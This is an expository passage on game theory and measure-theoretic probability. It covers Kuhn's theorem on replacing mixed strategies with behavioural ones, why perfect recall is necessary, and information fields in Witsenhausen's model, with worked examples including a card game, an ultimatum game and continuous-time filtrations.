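A player can also remember her actions but forget her information. If Alice sees a fair coin and Bob sees Alice's action but not the coin, then I_a = F and I_b = 𝒰_a. Memory of past actions holds, but memory of past information fails because I_a is not contained in I_b. The person with the desk who remembered the drawer but not the coin has the same fields.

The player mixes two pure strategies, each with probability 1/2:

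- Alice plays T on heads and B on tails, and Bob plays L.
- Alice plays B on heads and T on tails, and Bob plays R.

The first leads to (heads, T, L) or (tails, B, L), and the second to (heads, B, R) or (tails, T, R). Each of these four configurations has probability 1/4, and the other four never occur.

For a behavioural strategy, let x and y be the probabilities that Alice plays T on heads and on tails, and let s and t be the probabilities that Bob plays L after T and after B. To reproduce the mixture, it would have to satisfy

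- P(heads, T, L) = ½xs = 1/4,
- P(heads, T, R) = ½x(1 − s) = 0,
- P(tails, T, R) = ½y(1 − s) = 1/4.

The first equation requires x > 0, so the second gives s = 1. The third probability is then 0 instead of 1/4. When Bob sees T, he would have to play L if the coin shows heads and R if it shows tails, but he cannot tell which. Under the mixture he does not need to know, because the shared draw determines his action.

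An opponent can make this costly too. Let the opponent name L or R, and let the player win 1 if Bob plays the other action and the configuration is one of the four that the mixture produces. With the mixture, she wins with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent names. With separate draws, she wins with probability

½[xs + (1 − y)t] if the opponent names R, and

½[(1 − x)(1 − t) + y(1 − s)] if the opponent names L.

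She wants to make the smaller of these as large as possible. For fixed s and t, both are linear in x and y, so there is a best choice in which x or y is 0 or 1. The four cases differ only in the labels, so take x = 1. Raising t can then only help, so set t = 1. This leaves ½(s + 1 − y) and ½y(1 − s). For y of at least 1/2, the best s makes them equal, which gives s = (2y − 1)/(1 + y) and a winning probability of

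y(2 − y) / (2(1 + y)).

(For smaller y, she cannot guarantee more than 1/4.) The maximum is at y = √3 − 1, where she wins with probability 2 − √3, or about 0.27. Separate draws therefore guarantee her only slightly more than half of what the mixture does.

Here even a shared draw does not fully replace the missing memory. As in the example with the desk, no pure strategy makes Bob's action depend on the coin when Alice's does not, so no mixture of pure strategies can either. The player does not have A-loss recall, because she forgets the coin rather than a choice of her own.

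### Why perfect recall is necessary

Heymann and colleagues prove a general result that covers both examples. Consider a player with finitely many agents, each of whom has at least two actions. Suppose the game is playable and she satisfies partial causality with some configuration-ordering φ, so that what each of her agents knows does not depend on the actions of her later agents. As before, κ is a list of her agents, z is its last agent, and E is the set of those before him. Suppose that for some κ there are two configurations h⁺ and h⁻ in H_κ such that

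- z has the same information at h⁺ and h⁻, but
- some agent in E had different information or took a different action.

Then, by the theorem, there are probabilities for Nature, strategies for the other players and a mixed strategy for her such that no behavioural strategy of hers, even one designed for those probabilities and opponents, gives the same distribution over H as the mixed strategy.

Each agent needs at least two actions because forgetting does not harm an agent who has no choice. Thompson makes the same assumption about the moves in a tree.

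The proof has one case for each kind of forgetting. In both cases, we can assume that z takes different actions in h⁺ and h⁻, because changing his action doesn't change his information or that of the agents before him.

In the first case, some earlier agent took different actions in h⁺ and h⁻. The player tosses one fair coin for all her agents, who all take their actions from h⁺ on heads and from h⁻ on tails. The other players do the same with their own coins, and Nature gives positive probability to the states in h⁺ and h⁻, so both configurations have positive probability.

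Suppose a behavioural strategy led to the same distribution as the shared toss. At h⁺, each of her agents would have to take his action from h⁺ with positive probability. At h⁻, agent z would have to take his action from h⁻ with positive probability, and he would do the same at h⁺ because he cannot tell the two apart. Since the draws are independent, the earlier agents would act as in h⁺ and z as in h⁻ with positive probability. This never happens under the shared toss, so the two distributions would differ. In the card game, h⁺ is (T, L), h⁻ is (B, R), and the combination that never occurs under the shared toss is (T, R).

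In the second case, z always knows what the earlier agents did, but not everything they knew. Some earlier agent b had different information in h⁺ and h⁻ but took the same action in both. If b took that action every time, it would reveal nothing about what he knew, so the proof makes his action depend on both his information and the shared toss. If the toss comes out the first way, b takes the action when he has the information from h⁺ and a different action otherwise. If it comes out the second way, he does the reverse. Agent z takes his action from h⁻ only if the toss came out the second way and he has the same information that he has at h⁺ and h⁻. Otherwise he takes his action from h⁺.

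Agent z therefore never takes his action from h⁻ when b had the information from h⁺. With separate draws he sometimes would, by the same argument as in the first case. In the coin example, b is Alice and z is Bob, with h⁺ = (heads, T, L) and h⁻ = (tails, T, R). The construction differs from the mixture above only in its second pure strategy, under which Bob plays R after T and L after B. This difference does not affect the three equations that led to the contradiction.

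### A case that the condition misses

In a finite game, the condition on h⁺ and h⁻ is not quite the negation of perfect recall, although Heymann and colleagues state that it is. The condition compares only configurations in which the player's agents have acted in the same order so far, but an agent may also be unable to tell which order applies.

The earlier example with the bell shows the problem. The player lacks perfect recall because Alice, when she hears nothing, does not know whether she is moving first (heads) or Bob has already gone right (tails). But among the configurations with tails, silence means that Bob has gone right, so Alice can distinguish everything he knew and did. Among those with heads, Bob can likewise distinguish everything Alice knew and did. Therefore, no pair h⁺ and h⁻ satisfies the condition.

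The conclusion of the theorem still holds in this example. Let the coin be fair, and let the player mix two pure strategies equally. In both, Bob goes left on heads. In the first, Bob goes right on tails and Alice plays T if she hears nothing. In the second, Bob goes left on tails and Alice always plays B. Alice then plays T half the time on heads, and whenever Bob goes right on tails. To reproduce this, a behavioural strategy would need Alice's single probability of playing T when she hears nothing to be both 1/2 and 1.

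Thompson's theorem for trees covers this case. If any move in an information set follows an earlier choice by the player, the theorem requires every move in that set to follow the same choice. Alice's information set for silence doesn't meet this condition, because it contains one move that follows Bob's choice and another that does not.

### Kuhn, Thompson and Schwarz

In a memorandum that the RAND Corporation issued in January 1952, Thompson credits Kuhn with introducing behavioural strategies in a 1950 note and with proving that perfect recall is sufficient for replacing mixed strategies with behavioural ones. Thompson then proves that it is also necessary. Kuhn's 1953 paper, which most later authors cite, covers both directions for finite games.

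Thompson's proof of necessity works much like the card game. It takes two plays that reach the same information set after different histories, and a mixture that gives each positive probability. It then defines three payoff functions, each equal to 1 for certain endings and 0 for all others. The mixture has a positive expected payoff under the first two and zero under the third, which equals 1 only if the player begins as in one play and continues as in the other. Any behavioural strategy with a positive expected payoff under the first two also has one under the third.

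Schwarz (1974), in *Ways of randomizing and the problem of their equivalence*, extended the necessity of perfect recall beyond countable cases and explained an apparent discrepancy between game theorists' and statisticians' results. According to Heymann and colleagues, the player in Schwarz's theorem may act countably many times, but in a fixed order. In their own theorem, she acts only finitely many times, but the order may vary, and her action sets may be any measurable spaces with at least two elements.

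On infinite sets, perfect recall may fail even if no pair h⁺, h⁻ meets the theorem's condition. Without such a pair, for each κ, what the earlier agents knew and did is a function of what z knows, wherever the order begins with κ. But this function need not be measurable, and if it is not, the inclusions between fields that define perfect recall may not hold. Heymann and colleagues therefore state their theorem in terms of pairs of configurations, and note that Schwarz also had to use a weaker version of perfect recall.

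## An offer chosen from a continuum

In the ultimatum game, Alice offers Bob a share x of a sum of 1, where x is between 0 and 1. Bob sees the offer and accepts (Y) or rejects it (N). If he accepts, he receives x and Alice keeps 1 − x; otherwise neither receives anything. In the earlier cases every agent had finitely many actions, so a list of atoms specified each field. Here Alice chooses from an interval, so two different fields can have the same atoms.

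Heymann and colleagues model the game as follows. Alice's action set [0, 1] carries the Borel field ℬ and Bob's action set {Y, N} carries the complete field. Nature plays no role, so H = [0, 1] × {Y, N}. Alice's field is trivial, and Bob's is

I_b = ℬ ⊗ {∅, {Y, N}}.

Each of Bob's atoms contains one offer with both replies. A strategy for Alice is a single offer. A rule for Bob is given by the set A of offers he accepts, and it is a strategy exactly when A belongs to ℬ. The model is sequential, so it is playable.

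The continuum also affects the equilibria. If offers had to be in whole cents and Bob accepted everything except zero, Alice would offer one cent. With a continuum, she has no best reply to this rule, because she could always do better by halving a positive offer. If Bob also accepts zero, her best reply is to offer zero. For any t, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which Alice offers t and Bob threatens to accept only t or more.

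### Rules that the Borel field excludes

If we replace ℬ with the complete field over [0, 1] in both Alice's action field and Bob's information field, Bob's atoms stay the same, but every set A now gives him a strategy, including sets that are not Borel.

The standard example of such a set puts two offers in the same group if they differ by a rational number. Let V contain exactly one offer from each group. For each rational q from 0 up to but not including 1, shift V by q, with anything that passes 1 re-entering at 0. These countably many copies do not overlap, and together they cover all the offers below 1. Suppose Alice draws her offer uniformly. Shifting a set does not change its uniform probability, so if V had probability p, every copy would too, and these probabilities would have to add up to 1. But their sum is 0 if p = 0, and infinite otherwise. If Bob accepts exactly the offers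 in V, his probability of accepting is therefore undefined, and so is his expected payoff. With the Borel field, this rule is not a strategy, so the problem does not arise.

Whether the complete field causes trouble depends on how Bob evaluates his rules. Suppose a machine makes the offer, so that x is a state of Nature, and Bob receives 1/4 whenever he rejects. If he judges a rule by its worst outcome, any rule that accepts only offers of at least 1/4 guarantees him 1/4. The set of accepted offers need not be Borel, since the lowest payoff exists either way. Heymann and colleagues note that with such preferences even the payoff function need not be measurable. If Bob instead expects a uniform offer and maximises his expected payoff, his best rule is to accept exactly the offers of at least 1/4, which gives him an expected payoff of 15/32 + 2/32 = 17/32. This set is Borel, so restricting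 him to Borel rules does not lower his best expected payoff.

Heymann and colleagues conclude that anyone who needs probability distributions over infinite sets must replace the complete field, which they call perfect information, with the Borel field, which they call "approximate" perfect information. "Approximate" is a little misleading, because Bob sees the offer exactly in both models, and the fields differ only in which rules he may use. The conclusion is also slightly too strong. If Alice's random offer always comes from a fixed countable list, every set of offers has a probability, and the complete field causes no problem. Some sets that are not Borel also have an unambiguous probability under every random offer, so the Borel field excludes more sets than it has to.

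### Drawing a rule at random

In the card game, a mixed strategy was a probability distribution over finitely many pure strategies. Bob's pure strategies are now all the Borel subsets of [0, 1]. To put probabilities on them, we need a field over this collection of sets. To calculate how often he accepts a random offer, we also need the set of pairs

E = {(A, x) : x ∈ A}

to be an event in the product of that field and ℬ. Aumann announced in *Spaces of measurable transformations* (1960), and proved in *Borel Structures for Function Spaces*, that no field over the rules achieves this, not even the complete one. The announcement has only three references, one of which is Kuhn's 1953 paper on games.

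The proof builds the Borel sets in stages, starting from the intervals with rational endpoints. Each later stage adds countable unions and complements of sets from earlier stages, and the stages run through all the countable ordinals. Every Borel set appears at some stage, but no stage contains them all. If E were an event in the product field, it would appear at some stage of a similar construction that starts from rectangles, each of which combines an event about the rule with an interval of offers. For any rule A, keeping only the pairs that contain A reduces each rectangle to its interval or to the empty set, so the same construction produces {x : x ∈ A}, which is A. Every Borel set would therefore appear by the stage at which E appears, which is a contradiction.

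Aumann also showed that a smaller collection of rules has a suitable field exactly when some stage contains every rule in the collection. Bob can therefore randomise over all the open sets, over all the closed sets, or over any countable collection of Borel sets. If there were only countably many possible offers, he could randomise over all his rules.

In *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games* (1964), Aumann solved this for games by putting the probabilities on a random number instead of on the rules. Bob draws w uniformly from [0, 1] and replies m(w, x) to an offer x, where m is measurable in the pair (w, x). For each fixed w, m(w, ·) is a pure strategy. The probability that Bob accepts x is the length of the set {w : m(w, x) = Y}, so we need no field over the strategies. For example, if Bob accepts x exactly when x ≥ w, he accepts it with probability x. Alice's expected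 payoff is then x(1 − x), so her best offer is 1/2, which gives each of them 1/4 on average. By the argument with stages, all the rules that a given m can select appear by some fixed stage, which may differ from one m to another.

Kuhn's use of one agent for each information set would suggest giving Bob a separate, independent fair coin for every possible offer. No jointly measurable m can represent this. If m(w, x) is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, its integral over the offers x in any interval has mean 0. The variance of the integral is the double integral of the covariances between the coins for x and y. This is also 0, because the covariances are zero except where x = y, and those pairs have no area. So with probability 1 the integral is zero over every interval with rational endpoints, which forces m(w, x) to be zero for almost every x. This is impossible because m is always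 +1 or −1. Giving each of Witsenhausen's agents one random number avoids this difficulty, since the same number covers all the agent's possible observations.

In the version that Heymann and colleagues use, agent c's random number w_c, drawn uniformly and independently of the others, has its own copy 𝒲_c of the Borel field. The three kinds of strategy then differ only in the field with respect to which each agent's map m_a, from the random numbers and the configuration to his actions, must be measurable:

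- for a mixed strategy, (the product of 𝒲_c over all the player's agents c) ⊗ I_a,
- for a behavioural strategy, 𝒲_a ⊗ I_a,
- for a pure strategy, I_a alone.

Each field in the list contains the next, so every pure strategy is behavioural and every behavioural strategy is mixed. The partners in the card game can use w_a to carry out their shared toss. If w_a < 1/2, Alice plays T and Bob plays L. Otherwise, Alice plays B and Bob plays R. Bob's map then depends on w_a, so the strategy is mixed but not behavioural.

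With this device Aumann extended Kuhn's theorem to a player who chooses from Borel sets and acts countably many times in a fixed order.

Milchtaich objects more generally that the choice of a field over an infinite set of strategies is arguably arbitrary, because nothing in the game determines it. Milchtaich proposes requiring probabilities to add up only over finitely many events, instead of countably many. A mixed strategy is then a possibly incomplete description of what the player will do, rather than a procedure for choosing at random. The argument against V fails under this weaker requirement, since each copy of V can have probability 0 while their union has probability 1. However, limits and repeated integrals, on which most calculations with continuous distributions depend, no longer behave as usual.

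### A field that separates every offer

The Borel and complete fields show that fields with the same atoms can allow different sets of strategies. A more extreme example, from Patrick Billingsley's textbook on probability, raises doubts about whether a field measures knowledge at all. Let 𝒞 consist of the subsets of [0, 1] that are countable or have a countable complement. This field contains every one-point set, so for any two offers, some event in 𝒞 contains one and not the other. But 𝒞 does not contain the interval from 0 to 1/2. Its only intervals of positive length are [0, 1] itself and [0, 1] without one or both endpoints.

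Bob faces the machine again. The offer is drawn uniformly, and he receives 1/4 if he rejects it. If his information field is 𝒞, he can accept only a countable set of offers or all but a countable set, so he accepts with probability 0 or 1. The table compares this field with three others.

| Bob's field over the offers | Atoms | A best rule | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | one | accept everything | 1/2 |
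| generated by "at least 1/4" | two | accept if at least 1/4 | 17/32 |
| 𝒞 | one for each offer | accept everything | 1/2 |
| Borel | one for each offer | accept if at least 1/4 | 17/32 |

Bob does better with two atoms than with the single points, although the single points form the finer partition. Dubra and Echenique (2004), in *Information is not about measurability*, present a paradox of this kind, in which a decision-maker prefers less information to more. They conclude that a sigma-field does not adequately model what a signal conveys, and compare the models in the literature using Blackwell's theorem. By that theorem, one signal is at least as informative as another exactly when every decision-maker who maximises expected payoff does at least as well with the first as with the second.

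The paradox depends on how a field is formed from a partition. The events in 𝒞 are built from single points by countable unions and complements, but someone who sees the exact offer can also tell whether it lies in an interval, which is an uncountable union of points. *Formalization of Information* discusses a reply by Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro, who take all unions of cells of the partition, countable or not. A finer partition then always gives a larger field. But the partition into single points gives the complete field, which contains the set V, and V has no probability. *Formalization of Information* therefore keeps only the unions that are events in the model, which gives the Borel field here.

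Going the other way, from a field to a partition, is harder. Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro show that a larger field always carries more information when both fields are countably generated, meaning that a countable list of events generates each one. They replace any other field with a countably generated one that differs from it only by events of probability zero. Under the uniform distribution, every event in 𝒞 has probability 0 or 1, so they replace 𝒞 with the trivial field. On this view, 𝒞 carries no information, which agrees with Bob's payoff of 1/2.

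*Formalization of Information* reaches the opposite answer, but its argument assumes a conditional probability that does not exist. It argues that one of the two steps of Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro relies on knowledge and the other on belief, which may be false. For belief, it considers what Bob would be certain of after using his field, and assumes a conditional probability that, when the offer is x, assigns probability 1 to every event in 𝒞 that contains x. One of these events is {x}, so Bob would be certain of the offer, and 𝒞 would be as informative as the Borel field. But by the article's own definition, the probability assigned to any event must be a 𝒞-measurable function of x. The probability assigned to the interval from 0 to 1/2 would be 1 if x lies in the interval and 0 otherwise, which is not 𝒞-measurable because the interval is not in 𝒞. The answer of Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro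 therefore stands for this field.

The objection is correct about partitions, but it matters less for Witsenhausen's model, which defines strategies directly from fields. In that model, a larger field always gives the agent at least as many strategies. The field 𝒞 does not contain the field with two atoms, so the model gives no reason to expect 𝒞 to be more useful. The objection does rule out the informal reading of a field as a list of the points an agent can tell apart.

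### Readings and recall

Heymann and colleagues exclude fields like 𝒞 when they prove Kuhn's theorem. They assume that each of the player's agents has a reading Z_a, a measurable map from H to a Borel space, and that I_a consists of exactly the events

{h : Z_a(h) ∈ B}, for B in the field of that Borel space.

A Borel space here means a measurable space whose points can be matched one-to-one with those of some Borel subset of [0, 1] so that events match events. With this assumption, the model again includes the engineer's instrument, which Witsenhausen had removed. In the ultimatum game, Bob's instrument reading is the offer x.

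No such reading generates 𝒞. The field of a Borel space is countably generated, so any field that comes from a reading is too. Suppose a list of events E₁, E₂, … generated 𝒞. Each E_n is countable or has a countable complement, so all but countably many points lie on the same side of E_n. The whole list still has only countably many exceptions. Any two other points lie on the same side of every E_n, so no event in the generated field separates them, whereas 𝒞 separates every pair of points.

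A theorem usually credited to the probabilist Joseph Doob explains what readings contribute. If λ_a is measurable with respect to the field that Z_a generates, and the agent's action set is a Borel space, then

λ_a(h) = g(Z_a(h))

for some measurable map g. A strategy is therefore a rule that the agent applies to his reading, even with a continuum of readings. The proof is short for two actions. The set of configurations at which Bob accepts is an event in his field, so it has the form {h : Z_b(h) ∈ B}, and g can be "accept if the reading is in B". Countably many actions work the same way, and limits extend the argument to the rest. The proof of Kuhn's theorem needs readings for a related reason. It constructs an agent's separate draw by conditioning the player's random plan on what he knows, and conditional distributions behave well when one conditions on a measurable map between Borel spaces.

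Readings also let us compare two notions of recall. In the definitions of Aumann and others, a player recalls an earlier observation if some function recovers it from what she knows now. Heymann and colleagues instead require the inclusion of fields I_s ⊂ I_t. By Doob's theorem, this means that Z_s = f(Z_t) for a measurable f, whereas the function in the other definitions need not be measurable.

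Suppose that the offers carry the complete field and that Bob has two agents. The first learns only whether the offer lies in V, so his reading is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The second sees the offer itself and has the Borel field. The second agent's reading determines the first's, so a recall function exists. But V is not an event in the second agent's field, so he does not have memory of past information. Although he knows the exact offer, he has no permitted strategy that accepts exactly when the first agent's reading is 1.

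This example depends on giving the offers the complete field. The difference between the two ideas disappears if there are finitely many agents and Nature and all the action sets are Borel spaces. Another theorem of Blackwell's then implies that a countably generated field contains every event in ℋ that is a union of its atoms. If Z_s is any function of Z_t, each event in I_s is a union of atoms of I_t, so it belongs to I_t. Partitions are then reliable again, provided one considers only events in ℋ.

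### A continuum of dates

A continuum can also enter through time. In continuous time, the usual description of information is a filtration, a family of fields 𝒢_t over Ω, one for each date t ≥ 0, with 𝒢_s ⊂ 𝒢_t whenever s < t. This inclusion is memory of past information. A filtration differs from Witsenhausen's fields because its events concern only Nature. To get from one to the other, one needs the strategies λ and the solution map S_λ:

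𝒢_t^λ consists of the events {ω : S_λ(ω) ∈ G}, for G in I_t.

The field I_t is the same for all strategies, but 𝒢_t^λ may depend on the strategy. Jacka and Vidmar (2015), in *On the Informational Structure in Optimal Dynamic Stochastic Control*, build this dependence into a general theory for one controller with perfect recall, where each control has its own filtration. They use an example with two boxes to show why this is needed. Box 1 contains 0 or 1, and box 2 contains −1 or 1. The pairs (0, −1), (0, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1) have probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. A person chooses a box, sees its content and receives it as a reward. She then chooses again, and may take the same box for the same reward.

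Her best plan is to open box 1, take it again if it contains 1, and otherwise try box 2. If box 1 contains 1, she gets 2. If it contains 0, box 2 is worth 1/3 on average, so the plan is worth 1 + 1/6 = 7/6. Starting with box 2 is worth only 5/6. In Witsenhausen's model, the second agent's field has four atoms, one for each box and content she may have seen. As a field over Ω, her information describes box 1 under some plans and box 2 under others. The smallest single field that covers all plans describes both boxes. With that field, the calculated value of her position after opening box 1 averages 4/3, because she could then avoid box 2 whenever it contains −1. The average seems to rise from 7/6 to 4/3 just because she carried out her plan, which contradicts Bellman's principle, the basis of dynamic programming. With the filtration that belongs to her plan, the average stays at 7/6.

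The theory requires two controls that agree up to some time to yield the same information up to that time. For finitely many dates, this follows from sequentiality, since I_t depends only on Nature and the earlier actions. In continuous time, Jacka and Vidmar need substantial work to prove it when the time is random.

With a continuum of dates, one cannot test perfect recall step by step, because no date comes immediately before t. One must instead check that I_s ∨ 𝒰_s ⊂ I_t for all s < t. Also, every event in a product field over a continuum of agents depends on the actions of only countably many of them, so "the action is 0 at every date" is not an event. Continuous-time models usually avoid this problem by admitting only controls whose paths are regular enough to be determined by their values at rational dates. Independent random draws at every date lead to the same contradiction as Bob's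 separate coins for every offer.

A fixed order of play also no longer guarantees an outcome. Suppose one agent acts at each of the dates 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each sees all the earlier actions. Suppose also that each chooses 1 if every earlier agent chose 0, and chooses 0 otherwise. If some agent chooses 1, all the earlier ones chose 0, but the agent just before him also saw only zeros and should have chosen 1. If nobody chooses 1, every agent saw only zeros and should have chosen 1. These strategies therefore have no outcome. If each agent instead copies the one before him, there are two outcomes, all zeros and all ones. Nobody's information depends on later actions, but there is no first agent from whom to start solving the equations.

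The problem disappears if the dates are well-ordered, meaning that every nonempty set of dates has an earliest member. The same strategies then cannot produce two different outcomes, because at the first date where the outcomes differed, the agent would have the same information in both and so take the same action. One can construct an outcome by going through the dates in order. The half-line of dates t ≥ 0 is not well-ordered, because there is no earliest date after 0.

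Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, finds the same boundary in a theory that still uses trees. A stochastic extensive form has a forest of decision trees, one for each scenario that chance may produce. Objects similar to filtrations describe what the agents learn over time about which tree they are in, and the agents' choices must be compatible with this information. When such a form describes play by paths of actions over time, strategies determine outcomes properly if and only if the time axis is essentially well-ordered. This condition excludes games in ordinary continuous time.

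Rapsch treats them as limits of games that do. Players who react to each other at ever closer dates may, in the limit, all react at a single instant. An ordinary path can record only one action at each instant, so it loses the order of these reactions. Rapsch therefore extends the time axis "vertically", so that several steps can follow one another at the same instant, and calls the resulting model a stochastic process form. It has its own information sets, subgames and equilibria. The applications include timing games, such as one in which two firms decide when to adopt a new technology and each wants to move just before the other.

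Even a model with a single controller must specify exactly what she knows at each instant. Suppose that an alarm rings at an unpredictable time. One controller can press a button at the very moment it rings, and another can press it only afterwards, however soon. Probabilists express this difference with fields over Ω × [0, ∞), which treat the date as one more coordinate. The first controller has the optional field, generated by the right-continuous processes with left limits that are adapted to the filtration. The second has the smaller predictable field, generated by the left-continuous adapted processes. Both are Meyer sigma-algebras, a class that also includes fields between them. An intermediate field can describe a controller who reacts at once to a loud alarm but only afterwards to a quiet one.

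## The same partners when the second remembers

Alice and Bob are again two agents of one player, and each lays one card, but Bob now sees Alice's card before he lays his own. Alice's field is still trivial, while Bob's is I_b = 𝒰_a, with the atoms "top" and "bottom". The player has perfect recall, because Alice knew nothing and Bob knows what she did.

The partners no longer need a shared toss to play (T, L) and (B, R) each half the time. Alice tosses her own coin to choose between T and B, and Bob plays L after T and R after B. This is a behavioural strategy, and it gives the same distribution as the shared toss. Against the opponent who guesses the pair, separate draws now guarantee the player 1/2 instead of 1/4.

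Kuhn's theorem extends this to every mixed strategy of a player with perfect recall. It also lets us describe her strategies with fewer probabilities. Here she has 2 × 4 = 8 plans, so a mixed strategy has seven free probabilities, but a behavioural strategy has only three, one for Alice and one for each of Bob's atoms. If both partners also see a coin, the counts are 63 and 6.

### A recipe for finite games

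Suppose the player has drawn a plan from a mixed strategy μ, but her agents have not seen which one. When an agent has to act, he can rule out every plan that would have led to different actions from the ones he remembers. He then draws one of the remaining plans, in proportion to their probabilities under μ, and takes the action it prescribes.

For example, let μ consist of three plans:

- with probability 1/2, Alice plays T and Bob plays L;
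- with probability 1/4, Alice plays T and Bob plays R;
- with probability 1/4, Alice plays B and Bob plays R.

Alice remembers nothing, so she plays T with probability 3/4. If Bob sees T, the first two plans remain, and he plays L with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. If he sees B, only the third plan remains, and he plays R. The pair (T, L) then has probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, which matches its original probability.

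To write the recipe as a formula, take a configuration h and an agent a, and let E be the set of the player's agents who act before him in h. Let M_E(h) be the probability under μ of the plans λ with λ_b(h) = u_b for every b in E, and set M_∅(h) = 1. Then

β_a(u_a | G_a(h)) = M_(E∪{a})(h) / M_E(h),

where G_a(h) is again the atom of I_a that contains h. Heymann and colleagues give this formula in their 2020 paper on finite games.

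The recipe also works for the forgotten coin, once Bob remembers both the coin and Alice's action. The two equally likely plans were "T on heads, B on tails, then L" and "B on heads, T on tails, then R". Alice now plays T with probability 1/2 on either side of the coin. After heads and T, only the first plan fits, so Bob plays L. After tails and T, only the second fits, so he plays R. Bob could not tell from Alice's card alone which plan was in force.

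The order of play may vary too. Suppose the coin decides who goes first, whoever goes second sees the coin and the other's action, and the shared toss again chooses between (T, L) and (B, R). Under the recipe, whoever goes first chooses each of their two actions with equal probability, and the other plays the matching action.

If no plan in the mixture leads to what an agent remembers, the formula becomes 0/0. The 2020 paper then sets every action's probability to zero, which is a slip because the probabilities must add up to 1. Any distribution works here, since the player never reaches such an atom while she follows the recipe. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2026) has a version for trees that handles this case correctly, for instance by making all the actions equally likely.

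### Why the recipe works

The formula computes a probability for each configuration, but an agent can use it only if it gives the same answer throughout each of his atoms. This is where the finite proof needs perfect recall. Let h′ and h″ lie in the same atom of agent a. By perfect recall,

- the same agents of the player have acted before him, in the same order;
- they took the same actions in h′ as in h″;
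- each of them had the same information in h′ as in h″, so any plan selects the same action for him in both.

Agent a cannot tell h′ from h″, so any plan also selects the same action for him at both configurations. The plans counted in the numerator are therefore the same at both, and so are those counted in the denominator, which makes the ratio the same.

The recipe failed at this step when Bob could not see Alice's card. Under the shared toss, the formula gave L probability 1 at (T, L) and probability 0 at (B, L), although Bob could not tell the two apart.

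It remains to show that the separate draws give every configuration the right probability. Suppose the player's agents act in the order a₁, …, a_n in h, and write M_k for the probability of the plans that agree with h on the actions of the first k of them. The product of the separate draws is

(M₁/M₀) × (M₂/M₁) × … × (M_n/M_(n−1)) = M_n,

because M₀ = 1 and everything else cancels. The number M_n is the probability of the plans that agree with h on all her actions, which is exactly what the mixed strategy contributes to the probability of h. Nature and the other players contribute the same factor in both cases. (If M_n = 0, the first M_k that equals zero makes one of the separate draws zero as well.)

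The formula depends only on μ, so the same behavioural strategy replaces the mixed strategy against all opponents and for all probabilities of Nature's states. The 2020 paper assumes that the game is causal, but this argument needs only playability and perfect recall.

### When every single plan has probability zero

With a continuum of actions, the ratio may be 0/0 everywhere. Suppose a seller sets a price x between 0 and 1 in the morning and decides in the afternoon whether to advertise. She is a player with two agents, and the second sees the price. Her mixed strategy begins with a fair coin toss. On heads, she draws x uniformly and does not advertise. On tails, she draws x with density 2x, which makes high prices more likely, and advertises.

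Any particular price has probability zero, so the afternoon agent cannot divide by the probability of the plans that lead to it. But he can use densities. A price of x has density 1/2 from heads and x from tails, so he should advertise with probability

x / (1/2 + x) = 2x / (1 + 2x).

This is 1/2 at a price of 1/2 and 2/3 at a price of 1. He can carry it out by drawing his own uniform random number w and advertising if w is less than 2x/(1 + 2x).

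In general there may be no densities, so we use a regular conditional distribution instead. It measurably assigns a probability distribution to each possible value of an observation, and gives the correct joint distribution when averaged over the observation. Such distributions exist only under conditions on the spaces, and these conditions account for most of the assumptions in the general theorem.

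### The theorem for information fields

In their 2022 paper, Heymann and colleagues prove a version of Kuhn's theorem. If a player satisfies the assumptions in the table, then for any probability distribution ν for Nature, any mixed strategies for the other players and any mixed strategy for her, she has a behavioural strategy that gives the same probability distribution over H as her mixed strategy.

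| Assumption | Its job in the proof |
|---|---|
| The game is playable, and the outcome is a measurable function of Nature's state and everybody's random numbers | Every choice of strategies gives a probability distribution over H |
| If some of her agents take fixed actions and everyone else follows a pure strategy, the outcome is a measurable function of Nature's state and those actions | The integrals still make sense when only some of her agents draw separately |
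| She has finitely many agents | The proof replaces their draws one at a time, starting with the last |
| Nature is a Borel space | Conditional distributions exist for Nature's state and the random numbers together |
| Her agents' action sets are Borel spaces | One can separate an agent's action from a joint distribution and generate it from a uniform random number |
| A measurable reading with values in a Borel space generates each of her agents' fields | Conditioning on what an agent knows means conditioning on his reading |
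| She has perfect recall | Each agent knows enough to make the draw that the proof assigns to him |

In a finite game, only playability and perfect recall need checking, because the other assumptions hold automatically. The other players need not have perfect recall.

The theorem does not limit the number of agents the other players have, but the proof treats the space of everybody's random numbers as a Borel space, which it is only if there are countably many agents altogether. A game with a continuum of opponents would need a modified proof.

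### The proof, step by step

Fix ν and everyone's mixed strategies. Let w be everyone's random numbers, so that w and ω determine the outcome. As before, κ is a list of the player's agents, z is the last agent in κ, E is the set of agents before z in κ, and H_κ is the set of configurations in which the order of the player's agents begins with κ.

1. Condition on what z knows. Given z's reading at a configuration h in H_κ, the pair (w, ω) has a conditional distribution. For each w, the mixed strategy selects an action at h for z and for every agent in E, so this gives a joint distribution of their actions. Perfect recall enters here for the first time. The earlier agents' rules depend on what those agents knew, and unless z knows it too, he cannot determine which actions their rules select.

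2. Split off z's action. Disintegration is the general form of writing a joint probability as P(x) · P(y | x). It divides the joint distribution into a distribution for the earlier actions and a conditional distribution for z's action given the earlier ones. The proof then inserts the actions that the agents in E actually took in h. This uses perfect recall again, because z must remember those actions.

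3. Combine the lists. Agent z may come at the end of several different lists. Perfect recall tells him which one occurred, so he can use the distribution from step 2 that belongs to it.

4. Turn the distribution into a draw. If the actions are real numbers, z can take the smallest action at which the cumulative probability reaches his own random number w_z. Every Borel space corresponds to a Borel subset of [0, 1], so the same method works in general. The result is a behavioural strategy, because w_z is independent of the other agents' numbers. This step does not use perfect recall.

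5. Substitute one agent at a time. Take one complete order of the player's agents. At first they all follow the mixed strategy. Replace the last agent's action with his separate draw, then the second-last agent's, and so on back to the first. When it is z's turn, the agents after him already draw separately and those before him still follow the mixed strategy. A change in z's strategy cannot change what he sees, by the result that Heymann and colleagues proved for playable models, so only his action has to be replaced. Perfect recall enters once more, because the earlier agents' rules must again depend only on what z knows.

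6. Add up the orders. The sets of configurations that belong to the different complete orders are disjoint and cover H. Since the substitution preserves the integral over each set, it preserves the total.

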